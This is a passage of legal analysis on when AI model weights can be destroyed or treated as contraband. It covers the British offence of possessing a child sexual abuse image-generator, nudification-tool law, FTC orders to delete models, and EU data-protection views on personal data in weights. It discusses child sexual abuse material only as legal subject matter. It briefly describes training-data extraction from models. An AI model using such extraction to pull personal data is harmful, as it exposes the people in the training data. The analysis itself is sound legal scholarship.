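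If Stein finds that both training and any memorized copies were fair use, he cannot order anything destroyed under section 503 on those claims. If he finds that training was not fair use, the training sets would be the first to face destruction, and the *Times* would still have to connect the weights to particular articles. The second category in section 503 would matter most if he held that training was fair use but that the models had unlawfully reproduced articles. He allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November 2026 and had not ruled by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the case.

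## The British offence of possessing a child sexual abuse image-generator

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images. The owner can be guilty even if the generator contains no images and they have never run it. An American judge who finds that a model is an infringing copy may still let its owner keep it, but section 72 leaves no such choice. The section is the clearest case of a law that treats model weights as contraband per se, although the official text still marked it as not yet in force in late August 2026.

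British law already prohibited making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders were adapting off-the-shelf AI models to produce these images and selling each other the adapted models, which were not illegal. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, gave the House of Lords the same reason for the new offence in November 2025 (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government evidently did not think it could rely on the argument that weights already count as an image because someone can convert them into one.

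Most figures on the scale of the problem come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. According to the factsheet, the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

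These counts cover only what one charity found, so they depend partly on how hard it looked, and they measure images rather than generators. The factsheet's only figure for generators comes from a single web page that linked to models imitating 128 named victims of abuse. That figure supports the government's argument that the models can harm real children.

### What the prosecution must prove

Section 72 inserts the offence into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSA images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. Sections 73 and 74 create nearly identical offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

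A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A file of weights is information in electronic form, so a prosecutor would not have to answer the argument, which Stability AI made against Getty, that an "article" must be tangible. The word "service" covers a hosted model, which customers can use without receiving the file. It is less clear whether a customer possesses a service when the weights are on someone else's server, but using it to make a child sexual abuse image would be a separate offence.

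CSA images include indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they also include "prohibited images", which cover drawings and cartoons. The Scottish definition omits prohibited images, so possessing a model adapted only for cartoons could be an offence in England but not, under section 74, in Scotland.

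The offence also applies to British nationals and companies when they act abroad, so a British company could not avoid section 72 by keeping its weights on a foreign server. A developer could avoid the copyright rule in Getty's case that way.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, an offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also meet the notification requirements for sex offenders. The section does not provide for destroying the file. But the US Supreme Court's reasoning about narcotics would also apply, because an owner who got the file back would be committing the offence again.

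### Defences and the burden of proof

A person accused of possessing a generator has a defence if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of possessing, supplying or offering a generator also has a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This second defence does not cover making or adapting one.

In each case the accused has to "prove" the defence, which in English law normally means showing that it is more likely true than not. Elsewhere in the same Act, a person accused of deterring someone from reporting child abuse only has to produce enough evidence to raise a defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This difference suggests that Parliament meant to place the heavier burden on people accused of the image-generator offence, although judges have sometimes interpreted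 similar wording less strictly to protect the presumption of innocence.

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a large collection of image models and one of them is a child sexual abuse image-generator. The prosecution has to prove that he possessed it and that somebody made or adapted it for the prohibited use. He then has to prove that he had no cause for suspicion, which will be difficult if the file's name or description revealed its purpose.

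Further defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The last is not limited to the police, so a safety researcher could try to use it. However, the Act provides no general defence of having a "legitimate reason" for this offence, though it does for several related offences, such as the Scottish offence of possessing a manual on child abuse. A journalist or academic who keeps a generator for study therefore takes a considerable risk.

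### Platforms and company officers

Internet providers are not liable for merely carrying a generator across a network or storing it temporarily in transit. A site that hosts users' files, such as Hugging Face, commits no offence by storing a generator if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removes the file or disables access once it knows.

The protection does not require the site to inspect every upload, but a credible report about a particular model would make it hard for the site to keep claiming ignorance. The Act doesn't define "promptly" here, though its rules on reported intimate images set a 48-hour limit. The protection covers only files from users who are not acting under the site's control, so a company cannot use it for its own model.

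If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is guilty too. A technical director who knows that the company is selling access to a generator could go to prison. A director who carelessly failed to notice would not be liable under this clause, because it does not mention neglect. The Scottish section has no officer clause of its own.

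### Whether the offence is in force

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but by default each part of it starts only on a day that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. Some provisions, including those on safety testing and nudification tools, started on 29 June, but sections 72 to 74 did not. On 9 November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported a Ministry of Justice announcement that several other offences in the Act had started, among them possessing pornography that depicts strangulation. The announcement did not list the image-generator offence in section 72. This is only weak evidence that the offence had still not started, because the circular covered just four sections and separate regulations could have brought section 72 into force.

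Section 72 can only apply to conduct after its starting date, which on this evidence is no earlier than autumn 2026. But possession continues over time, so someone who acquired a generator years ago and still has it when the section starts will commit the offence from then on. Until the section starts, prosecutors have to charge people over the images.

### Four test cases

The wording gives fairly clear answers for three of the four files in this table. The fourth is harder.

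| File | Is it a CSA image-generator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose image model with effective safeguards | No | Its developer made it for ordinary pictures |
| General model that some users could misuse | No | The ability to produce CSA images is not enough |
| Small add-on trained to produce CSA images | Yes | Its maker built it to facilitate their creation |
| General model bundled with that add-on | The add-on is, and the bundle probably is | Somebody combined the files for the prohibited use |

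The developer of the second model may know that a few of its thousands of users will misuse it, but that is different from making it for their use. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for them. A developer who deliberately adapted a model for CSA images would be guilty even if the model also had many innocent uses, because the section does not require the prohibited use to be the only or main one.

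The add-on cannot produce any picture on its own. Without the word "facilitating", a defendant could have argued that it creates nothing.

The bundle's status depends largely on how its files are stored. If somebody has merged the add-on into the general model, the whole adapted file is a generator. If the two are separate files in the same folder, the general model is identical to copies that other people lawfully own. A court could treat the folder as a single "thing", but it would be odd to call the general model itself contraband per se on one laptop and a lawful program on another. The general model is more like the Plymouth, a lawful thing that the state may take because of how somebody used it.

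The purpose that matters seems to be that of the person who made or adapted the file, not the person who has it. Someone who knowingly keeps a generator out of curiosity is therefore guilty. Someone who downloads an unmodified general model with criminal intentions does not yet possess a generator, but would commit an offence on adapting the model or creating an abuse image.

A file alone may not show its maker's purpose, so a seller's description or messages with a buyer would often be better evidence than anything in the weights.

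### Why the offence depends on purpose

Parliament could have banned every model capable of producing child sexual abuse images. That would have covered many general-purpose image models, and probably every open-weight one if the law also counted what a model could do after someone adapted it. Design studios, universities and hobbyists with a copy of Stable Diffusion could then have faced up to five years in prison, even if they used it only for lawful purposes such as drawing landscapes.

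An offence based on what a model can generate would also have left owners with no lawful way to check whether they were committing it, because confirming that a model can generate an illegal image means creating one. An honest owner can more easily judge a model's purpose, usually from where it came from and how its maker described it.

A developer can release even a powerful model with no safeguards and stay outside section 72, provided that the developer did not make it for the prohibited use. Ofcom or other regulators may be able to act against a careless service, but that would not make the model file contraband.

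The Act may come closer to a capability test for chatbots. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Act also makes it an offence to create, supply or make available an AI chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. On that description, liability depends on what the chatbot produces, but merely possessing such a chatbot is not an offence.

A test based on memorized content would have been too narrow for Parliament's aim, because prosecutors would have had to extract a particular illegal image from the weights, and a generator need not contain one. It would also have been too broad, because it could have covered a general model that memorized an illegal image its developer had included in the training data by accident. Under section 72, a model is not a generator merely because its training set contained illegal images, as Stable Diffusion 1.5's did.

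The difference between images and weights also matters at the border. Section 84 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets customs officers scan a traveller's device if they reasonably suspect that it stores CSA images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and looks for matches with a police database of known material. An officer who suspected only that a laptop held a prohibited model could not use this power.

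### Authorized safety testing

Developers and child safety groups want to check whether models can produce illegal images, but they risk prosecution if a test produces one. Hanson told the Lords that this put testers in "significant legal jeopardy". In his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), he added that without testing, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

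Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for people whom the government authorizes to test technology. It distinguishes between investigating whether somebody made or adapted a thing for creating prohibited material and testing whether the thing can be used to create it. Parliament therefore treated purpose and capability as separate questions, and the possession offence depends only on purpose.

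The defences can cover possessing a generator, making child sexual abuse images, and several offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images. An earlier version of the bill covered only child sexual abuse material. According to a UK Parliament memorandum, the defences are intended for organizations with a legitimate need to test or investigate such technologies. Regulations can attach conditions to an authorization, allow the government to suspend or withdraw it, impose fees, and make breaches an offence punishable by a fine. Hanson promised that both Houses would have to approve the regulations.

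The government has been able to use this power since 29 June 2026, but a tester has a defence only after it has made regulations and authorized her. The same file could then be lawful in her laboratory but contraband in an unauthorized one, much as a hospital may hold drugs that its patients may not.

Section 111 also does not require anyone to test models, so a developer that prefers not to know what its model can produce breaches no duty under the section by not testing it. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government wanted authorized testers to assess models before release, and that some campaigners thought it should do more.

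### Nudification tools

Section 99 creates a separate offence for tools that generate fake intimate images of people. In October, the Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

| | CSA image-generators | Nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | No offence |
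| How to judge the purpose | Whether someone made or adapted the thing for the prohibited use | Whether a reasonable person would think so in all the circumstances |
| Defence of taking precautions | None | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Consent probably explains much of the difference. An adult can agree to a fake nude picture of herself, so a tool for making one has some lawful use, whereas a generator of child sexual abuse images has none outside policing and safety work. The reasonable-person test also makes it harder for a seller to use a disclaimer to avoid liability. An app advertised with before-and-after pictures of undressed women is a nudification tool even if the seller calls it a fashion editor in the terms of use.

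The man in the earlier example, who trained a small add-on to generate nude pictures of a colleague, would be guilty of making a nudification tool. A friend who received a copy and only kept it would not be guilty under section 99. If the man used the add-on to create a picture, he would commit another offence, and once section 102 is in force a court could order him to delete the picture. That power also covers stored data that someone can convert into an intimate image, but it is doubtful that this includes the add-on, which has never contained a nude picture of the colleague.

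### EU and US law

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalize the images, including realistic images of children who do not exist. It allows them to exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps purely for private use, if no real child's abuse images went into making them and there is no risk of distribution. The directive contains no offence of possessing the generator. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a replacement that would also address AI systems designed or adapted primarily for these crimes. The IWF was still urging the EU to act when it published its figures for the first half of 2026. The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply AI systems and people who use them professionally, so it is poorly suited to punishing a private person who keeps a file at home.

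Federal statutes in the United States also focus on images. They cover photographs of real children, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A separate statute covers obscene drawings. The definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data that can be converted into an image, so a prosecutor could argue that weights qualify. That argument would face the same technical objections as in Britain.

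It would be easier to treat the model as derivative contraband. Federal law allows the government to take property that an offender used, or intended to use, to commit a crime involving the images. This can include the computer and the model on it, but only after a court convicts the offender of that crime.

The US Constitution limits even bans on the images themselves. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images that were not obscene and involved no real child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material. The government appealed. If people may keep some of these images at home, a ban on possessing the software that makes them would be harder to defend, and it would also face free-speech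 objections to banning code.

Most American states have extended their laws on child sexual abuse images to AI-generated ones, but few address the tools used to make them. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing such images. This is narrower than the British offence because it does not cover possession and a developer who also had a lawful purpose could escape liability.

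The closest equivalent is in Tennessee, where knowingly possessing software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material has been a felony since July 2025. Because the offence requires knowledge, the prosecution must prove that the owner knew what the software was, whereas in Britain the owner would have to prove that he did not know.

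## US Federal Trade Commission orders to delete models

Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has obtained a series of orders that require companies to delete models they developed with data they had collected or used unlawfully. The FTC has focused mostly on how a company got its training data, whereas the British and Tennessee offences depend on what somebody built a model to do.

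Lawyers call these orders algorithmic disgorgement. The wrongdoer has to give up the software, much as he would give up the money he made in ordinary disgorgement. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone could recover the data from the weights. Each order binds a particular company and the people acting with it, so it doesn't make it illegal for everyone else to own the model.

### Cambridge Analytica

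The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Commissioner Noah Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that the company worked in 2014 with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, on an app that paid Americans a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. Half of them refused to share it, so the app began promising not to download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it still collected their Facebook user IDs.

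Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app. Kogan trained an algorithm on their survey answers and Facebook "likes" to predict personality from the likes alone. The algorithm could then score their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey. The app had collected data on 50 to 65 million of those friends, and Cambridge Analytica wanted the scores for targeting voters.

Once Kogan had trained the algorithm, Cambridge Analytica could have deleted every survey answer and still scored a new voter from her Facebook likes. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 therefore required the company to destroy both the Facebook data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated from the data "in whole or in part". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do this and 30 days to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also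 had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

The FTC had reason to want more than an assurance of deletion. Facebook had demanded deletion in December 2015, and Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica had certified that they had complied, but Phillips found that other people or companies still had the material. By the time of the order, Cambridge Analytica had been in bankruptcy for a year and a half.

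### Five settlements

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and developed face-recognition technology under the name Paravision. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users by telling them it would not apply face recognition unless they opted in and would delete their photos when they closed their accounts.

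The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum sets separate deletion requirements for pictures, the data derived from them and models. The company had 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers calculated from a picture of a face) of users who had not consented to them, and to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information. Everalbum had already closed the app in August 2020, but Weil reported in May 2021 that Paravision was still operating.

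In March 2022 the FTC used model deletion as a remedy for the first time in a children's privacy case. Kurbo, a weight-management app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), was for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it had collected names, weights and food diaries from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and had kept some of the data indefinitely. According to Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), the companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the affected models within 90 days and confirm the deletion under oath. An article on the legal site JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms, if any, the deletion requirement would cover.

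Edmodo ran an online platform for schools. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without their parents' consent, kept the data too long, and unfairly left schools and teachers to meet its legal duties. In *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave Edmodo 60 days to destroy data from accounts that still lacked permission and 90 days to delete the affected models, with a sworn statement confirming the deletion. The court also imposed a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on Edmodo's financial statements.

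A 2023 settlement required Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, to delete data, models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully, according to the FTC.

The FTC's December 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about how the company had used face recognition. The FTC alleged that hundreds of Rite Aid stores used it from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers with tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, and produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent people, and false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

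Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, the company had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos. Its chief executive must certify each year that the company is complying with the order.

### How much the definitions cover

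The table sets out which models or other products each order covers.

| Order | What the company must delete | Data that brings it within the order |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Any information or work product, including algorithms and equations | Facebook data collected through the app |
| Everalbum | Any models or algorithms | Biometric information from users of the Ever app |
| WW/Kurbo | Any models or algorithms | Personal information collected from children through Kurbo |
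| Edmodo | Any models or algorithms | Children's information collected without consent from a parent or authorization from a school |
| Ring | Models or algorithms that Ring has identified or could reasonably identify | Review and annotation of certain recordings from before March 2018 |
| Rite Aid | Algorithms and other products | Images collected for its face-recognition system |

The first five definitions include the words "in whole or in part". Read literally, they cover a model if the company used even one item of the listed data to develop it. They would cover the cat-and-dog classifier in the earlier example, even though nobody could recover any customer's photograph from it.

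The Everalbum order's definition of affected models goes further than the company's alleged wrongdoing. It covers models developed with biometric information from any of the app's users, including those who had opted in to face recognition. Everalbum could keep the face embeddings of users who consented within the 90 days, but it would have had to delete the models even if every user had consented the day after the order. The Kurbo definition is just as broad. Edmodo, by contrast, could keep a model trained only on data collected with permission, though a single child's unauthorized record would bring the model under the order.

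The Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders also use different verbs. Suppose Everalbum had used its face-recognition model to label licensed photographs, then trained a second model on those labels. The Cambridge Analytica wording would probably cover the second model, because it "originated" partly from users' faces. It is less certain that Everalbum "developed" it "using" their biometric information, because none of that information went into the second round of training.

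In the order against Ring, the FTC (2023) accepted a narrower definition, under which Ring has to delete only models that it has identified, or could reasonably identify, as coming from the recordings. A company therefore doesn't have to destroy all its models just because it cannot rule out that an old video was used to train one. The definition also benefits companies that keep poor records, although the word "reasonably" should stop a company from ignoring records that it has.

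### Proof of deletion

The Edmodo order required the company to report much more detail about data than about models. Edmodo had to report how many accounts had received a notice, how many had given permission, how many had refused and how many had not replied, but it only had to confirm that it had deleted the models. The order did not require Edmodo to list the models, their training dates or the places where it kept copies, or to have an independent expert look for remaining copies.

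The FTC can investigate further if it doubts a company's statement. In Everalbum's case, it can interview employees, pose as a customer and require the company to produce documents within ten days. A false statement could be prosecuted as perjury, and each breach of the order could bring civil penalties. But an investigator would need some reason for suspicion, and a company that secretly kept its weights on a drive would leave few outward signs.

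The Everalbum and Edmodo orders also allow a company to keep a model for as long as another legal duty requires, for example if the model is evidence in a lawsuit. The company must tell the FTC what it is keeping and why. When the duty ends, the company has 30 days to confirm under oath that it has deleted the model.

### The legal basis

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC can enforce it through its own administrative proceedings, which end in a cease-and-desist order, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. It can also ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under section 13(b). In the Kurbo and Edmodo cases, the FTC also relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which allows civil penalties.

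Neither section 5 nor section 13(b) mentions deleting software. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC go beyond banning the exact practice it has found, to prevent similar violations. He then summarized the deletion clause without explaining why preventing future deception required the company to destroy its algorithms.

A company could fight such a clause by arguing that deletion punishes past conduct. It might cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that section 13(b) does not authorize courts to award money for past violations. The FTC could reply that deletion is not a payment, and that a company that keeps using the model is still exploiting the deception. The FTC seems to have the better argument if the company still sells the model, and a weaker one if the model is stored unused in an archive.

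No court had to choose between these arguments in any of the six cases. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the FTC treated the allegations as true. The other five companies settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to judicial review, and Edmodo agreed not to appeal. A judge can sign a negotiated order without deciding whether the FTC could have won the same terms in a contested case.

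### OkCupid's photographs and Clarifai's models

In September 2014 the head of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid asking for its users' photographs. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's owner gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photographs, along with demographic and location data. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. Clarifai paid nothing, and no contract restricted what it could do with the photographs.

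The FTC did not order the deletion of any model in its case against OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 30 March, prohibits the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It contains no deletion clause, and Clarifai was not a defendant.

Clarifai deleted the models itself. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Trahan welcomed the deletion but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called the issue baseless and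 partisan.

Copying the Everalbum clause into the OkCupid order would have achieved little, because Clarifai, not OkCupid, had the models. A clause like Rite Aid's could have made OkCupid tell Clarifai to delete them, but OkCupid had no contract it could use to enforce that instruction. To compel Clarifai, the FTC would probably have had to bring a case against it, and Clarifai had made no promises to OkCupid's users. The FTC could have tried to show that Clarifai's own conduct was unfair, but that would have been harder than proving that OkCupid broke its privacy policy.

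The deletion came more than 11 years after the transfer. Face recognition has improved so much since 2014 that Clarifai probably lost little by giving up models from that time. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows whether those models survive elsewhere, through licensing or in models derived from them.

### Removing the profit from unlawful collection

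Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made the main argument for requiring deletion when the agency announced the Everalbum settlement. He called the requirement an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest. Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both had kept the algorithms they had built or improved with the data. A rich company can treat a fine as the price of a data set. If it must also give up the model, it has much less reason to collect the data unlawfully.

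Deletion matters more when the FTC cannot impose a fine. Reuters reports that the agency had no authority to seek penalties for the violations alleged against OkCupid, and the Everalbum order did not include a fine either. An order to delete only users' pictures would have let Everalbum keep the technology it had built from them.

The remedy is also simpler to apply than one based on memorization, regardless of the model's size, because investigators can use training records and the company's emails instead of extraction experiments.

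### When deletion does not fit the harm

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion often does not fit the harm. She distinguishes wrongs a company commits in creating a model from harm the model causes in use. The Rite Aid case supports her criticism. Customers suffered because the system misidentified them and employees acted on its alerts. The deletion clause covers algorithms developed from Rite Aid's images, so it would not require anyone to delete the faulty software if a supplier had trained it on other images. The five-year ban did more to protect customers.

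Even when the wrong was collecting the data, the effect of deletion depends heavily on the model. Suppose a photo app takes a million pictures from its users without permission, and one of them shows a woman called Ana. The company trains a small face-recognition model on those pictures alone. It also includes them in the training set of two billion pictures for a large general model. The values in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that every picture contributes equally.

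| | Small face-recognition model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the training set | 1 million | 2 billion |
| Share taken without permission | 100% | 0.05% |
| Value of the model | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Value due to those pictures | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Value due to Ana's picture | $1 | $0.50 |

Deleting the small model removes only what the company gained from its users, while deleting the large one destroys 2,000 times that amount. This figure crudely assumes that all training data contributes equally. A million faces may matter a lot to the model's ability to recognize people but hardly affect its ability to write code. No plausible adjustment would make the two deletions equally proportionate, but the phrase "in whole or in part" covers both models, and would do so even if every user except Ana had given permission.

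Neither deletion helps Ana much. The small model converts faces into embeddings and does not generate pictures, so it is unlikely to reproduce her photograph. The company recognizes her by comparing a new picture with the embedding it has on file for her, and deleting that embedding stops this. A replacement model trained only on other people's faces would recognize her just as well if someone gave it her picture again. The large model could harm her more directly if it had memorized her photograph, as Stable Diffusion memorized the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. The FTC's definitions do not distinguish between a model that can reproduce her face and one that cannot.

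Deletion can also hurt people who had no part in the wrongdoing. Lee points out that many companies may supply, adapt and use a single AI system. If a hospital and a translation agency had built services on the large model, deleting it would end both services because of pictures that neither had seen.

The FTC has used milder terms in some cases. Its 2023 settlement over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, required the company to delete certain children's recordings and location data and barred it from training algorithms on them, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). For the large model in the example, an order could require the company to pay for using the million pictures in the current version and leave them out of the next one. That would be more proportionate, but the company could keep selling the current model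 until it was ready to replace it, so Chopra's objection to letting companies keep the product would apply again.

None of the six deletion orders targeted a large general-purpose model, so the FTC did not have to choose between these options. It also negotiated with companies that had little reason to fight. Everalbum had closed its app, Rite Aid was bankrupt, and Kurbo may have had no model to lose. A developer facing the loss of a billion-dollar model would have much more reason to make a court decide whether the FTC Act allows the remedy.

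## Personal data in the weights: the Hamburg and European regulators' answers

The FTC can seek a model's deletion whether or not any training data remains in the weights. In Europe, a model's legal treatment depends heavily on whether its weights contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulates the processing of personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Merely storing such data counts as processing it.

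Suppose a hospital in Lyon downloads an open-weight model and uses it only to summarize letters. If the weights contain personal data about a stranger called Mia Müller, the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping the file, such as a legitimate interest that her interests do not override. She can ask the hospital what data the file holds about her and demand that it correct or, in some circumstances, erase that data. If the weights contain no personal data, the hospital's data protection duties cover only the model's inputs and outputs.

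Like the copyright cases, this dispute is about what the weights contain, but the threshold is different. A single birth date is enough to count as personal data, the wording doesn't have to match the training data, and false statements about a person count too. But the GDPR protects only living people, so a model could reproduce the whole of *Frankenstein* without holding any personal data from it. The GDPR also allows organizations to keep personal data under certain conditions, so weights that contained some would be more like a hospital's patient records than contraband per se.

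### The Hamburg argument

The best authority for the hospital is *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. It concludes that a language model stores no personal data.

The Commissioner considers only the model, not the chatbot built around it, which may also search the web or a database for names. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") splits into eight tokens, starting with "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The same tokens occur in unrelated words. For example, the "ogen" that ends "gelogen" also ends "personenbezogen", the German for "personal" in "personal data".

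The model learns how these fragments relate to one another. In many contexts "Mü" continues with "ller" more often than with "he", as in "Mühe" (effort). The Commissioner regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about Mia Müller.

The legal argument relies on earlier rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something of theirs. In the Commissioner's view, neither a token nor its relationship to other tokens points to anyone in this way, so it doesn't matter how easily a person could be identified.

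In response to researchers who extract personal details from models, the Commissioner also points out that the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to tell a memorized fact from an invented one. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. When Nasr and others extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023, they put the cost at about $200. The Commissioner replied that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

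On this view, the hospital can store the model without considering data protection law, and Mia Müller can demand corrections only to the chatbot's output about her. If the developer broke the law in training the model, only the developer is responsible.

### Objections to the token argument

The argument about fragments is too broad, because a handwritten page about Mia Müller certainly relates to her even though no single letter on it does. A language model also predicts each token from all the text before it, not just from the previous fragment. If it reliably completes "Mia Müller, a dentist in Kiel, was born on" with the right date, it has learned something about her as well as about German.

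The argument about effort is stronger, especially for private people. Most of them appear too rarely in the training data for a model to memorize much about them, and chatbots often invent plausible details. But Mia Müller can recognize her own birthday without seeing the training data, and a model with no other clues would seldom guess it, since an 80-year span contains about 29,000 dates. Extraction has also become easier since the paper appeared. In 2025, Gemini and Grok produced long stretches of novels when researchers just asked them to continue the text.

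Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that August that the paper's conclusion was already controversial. Other German regulators have taken different positions. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the regulator in Baden-Württemberg wrote in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data may identify a person. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Munich court later found, in a copyright case, that song lyrics were embodied in OpenAI's weights, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view that everything a model produces is newly created.

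### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, to settle the matter. The EDPB answered in December with its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators should take the opinion into account when they investigate a model, though it lacks the force of a court ruling.

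The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Some models never are, such as one that a developer has adapted to imitate a particular person's voice. In others, personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, even if the developer didn't intend it. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
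- The likelihood that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Regulators must consider all the means that the company "or another person" is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. An "insignificant" likelihood can be above zero, so a fact that emerges once in 10²¹ tries would presumably not count.

But the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. That includes public figures such as prime ministers and footballers, whose dates of birth any good chatbot can give from memory. If the test is read literally, nearly every large language model trained on the web seems to fail it. The Board doesn't draw that conclusion, and leaves the regulator concerned to assess each model.

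How a developer releases a model affects the regulator's assessment. A model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people could attack it. Output filters reduce the risk that queries will extract personal data, but they don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting it. The Board also wants regulators to consider unintended disclosure, so even the provider of a hosted model has to consider the risk that its weights will leak.

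### What a developer has to show

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to document the claim. The Board lists useful evidence, starting with decisions made before training, but says the list is neither complete nor compulsory. Regulators can ask how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out unnecessary personal data, and whether it used differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the weights.

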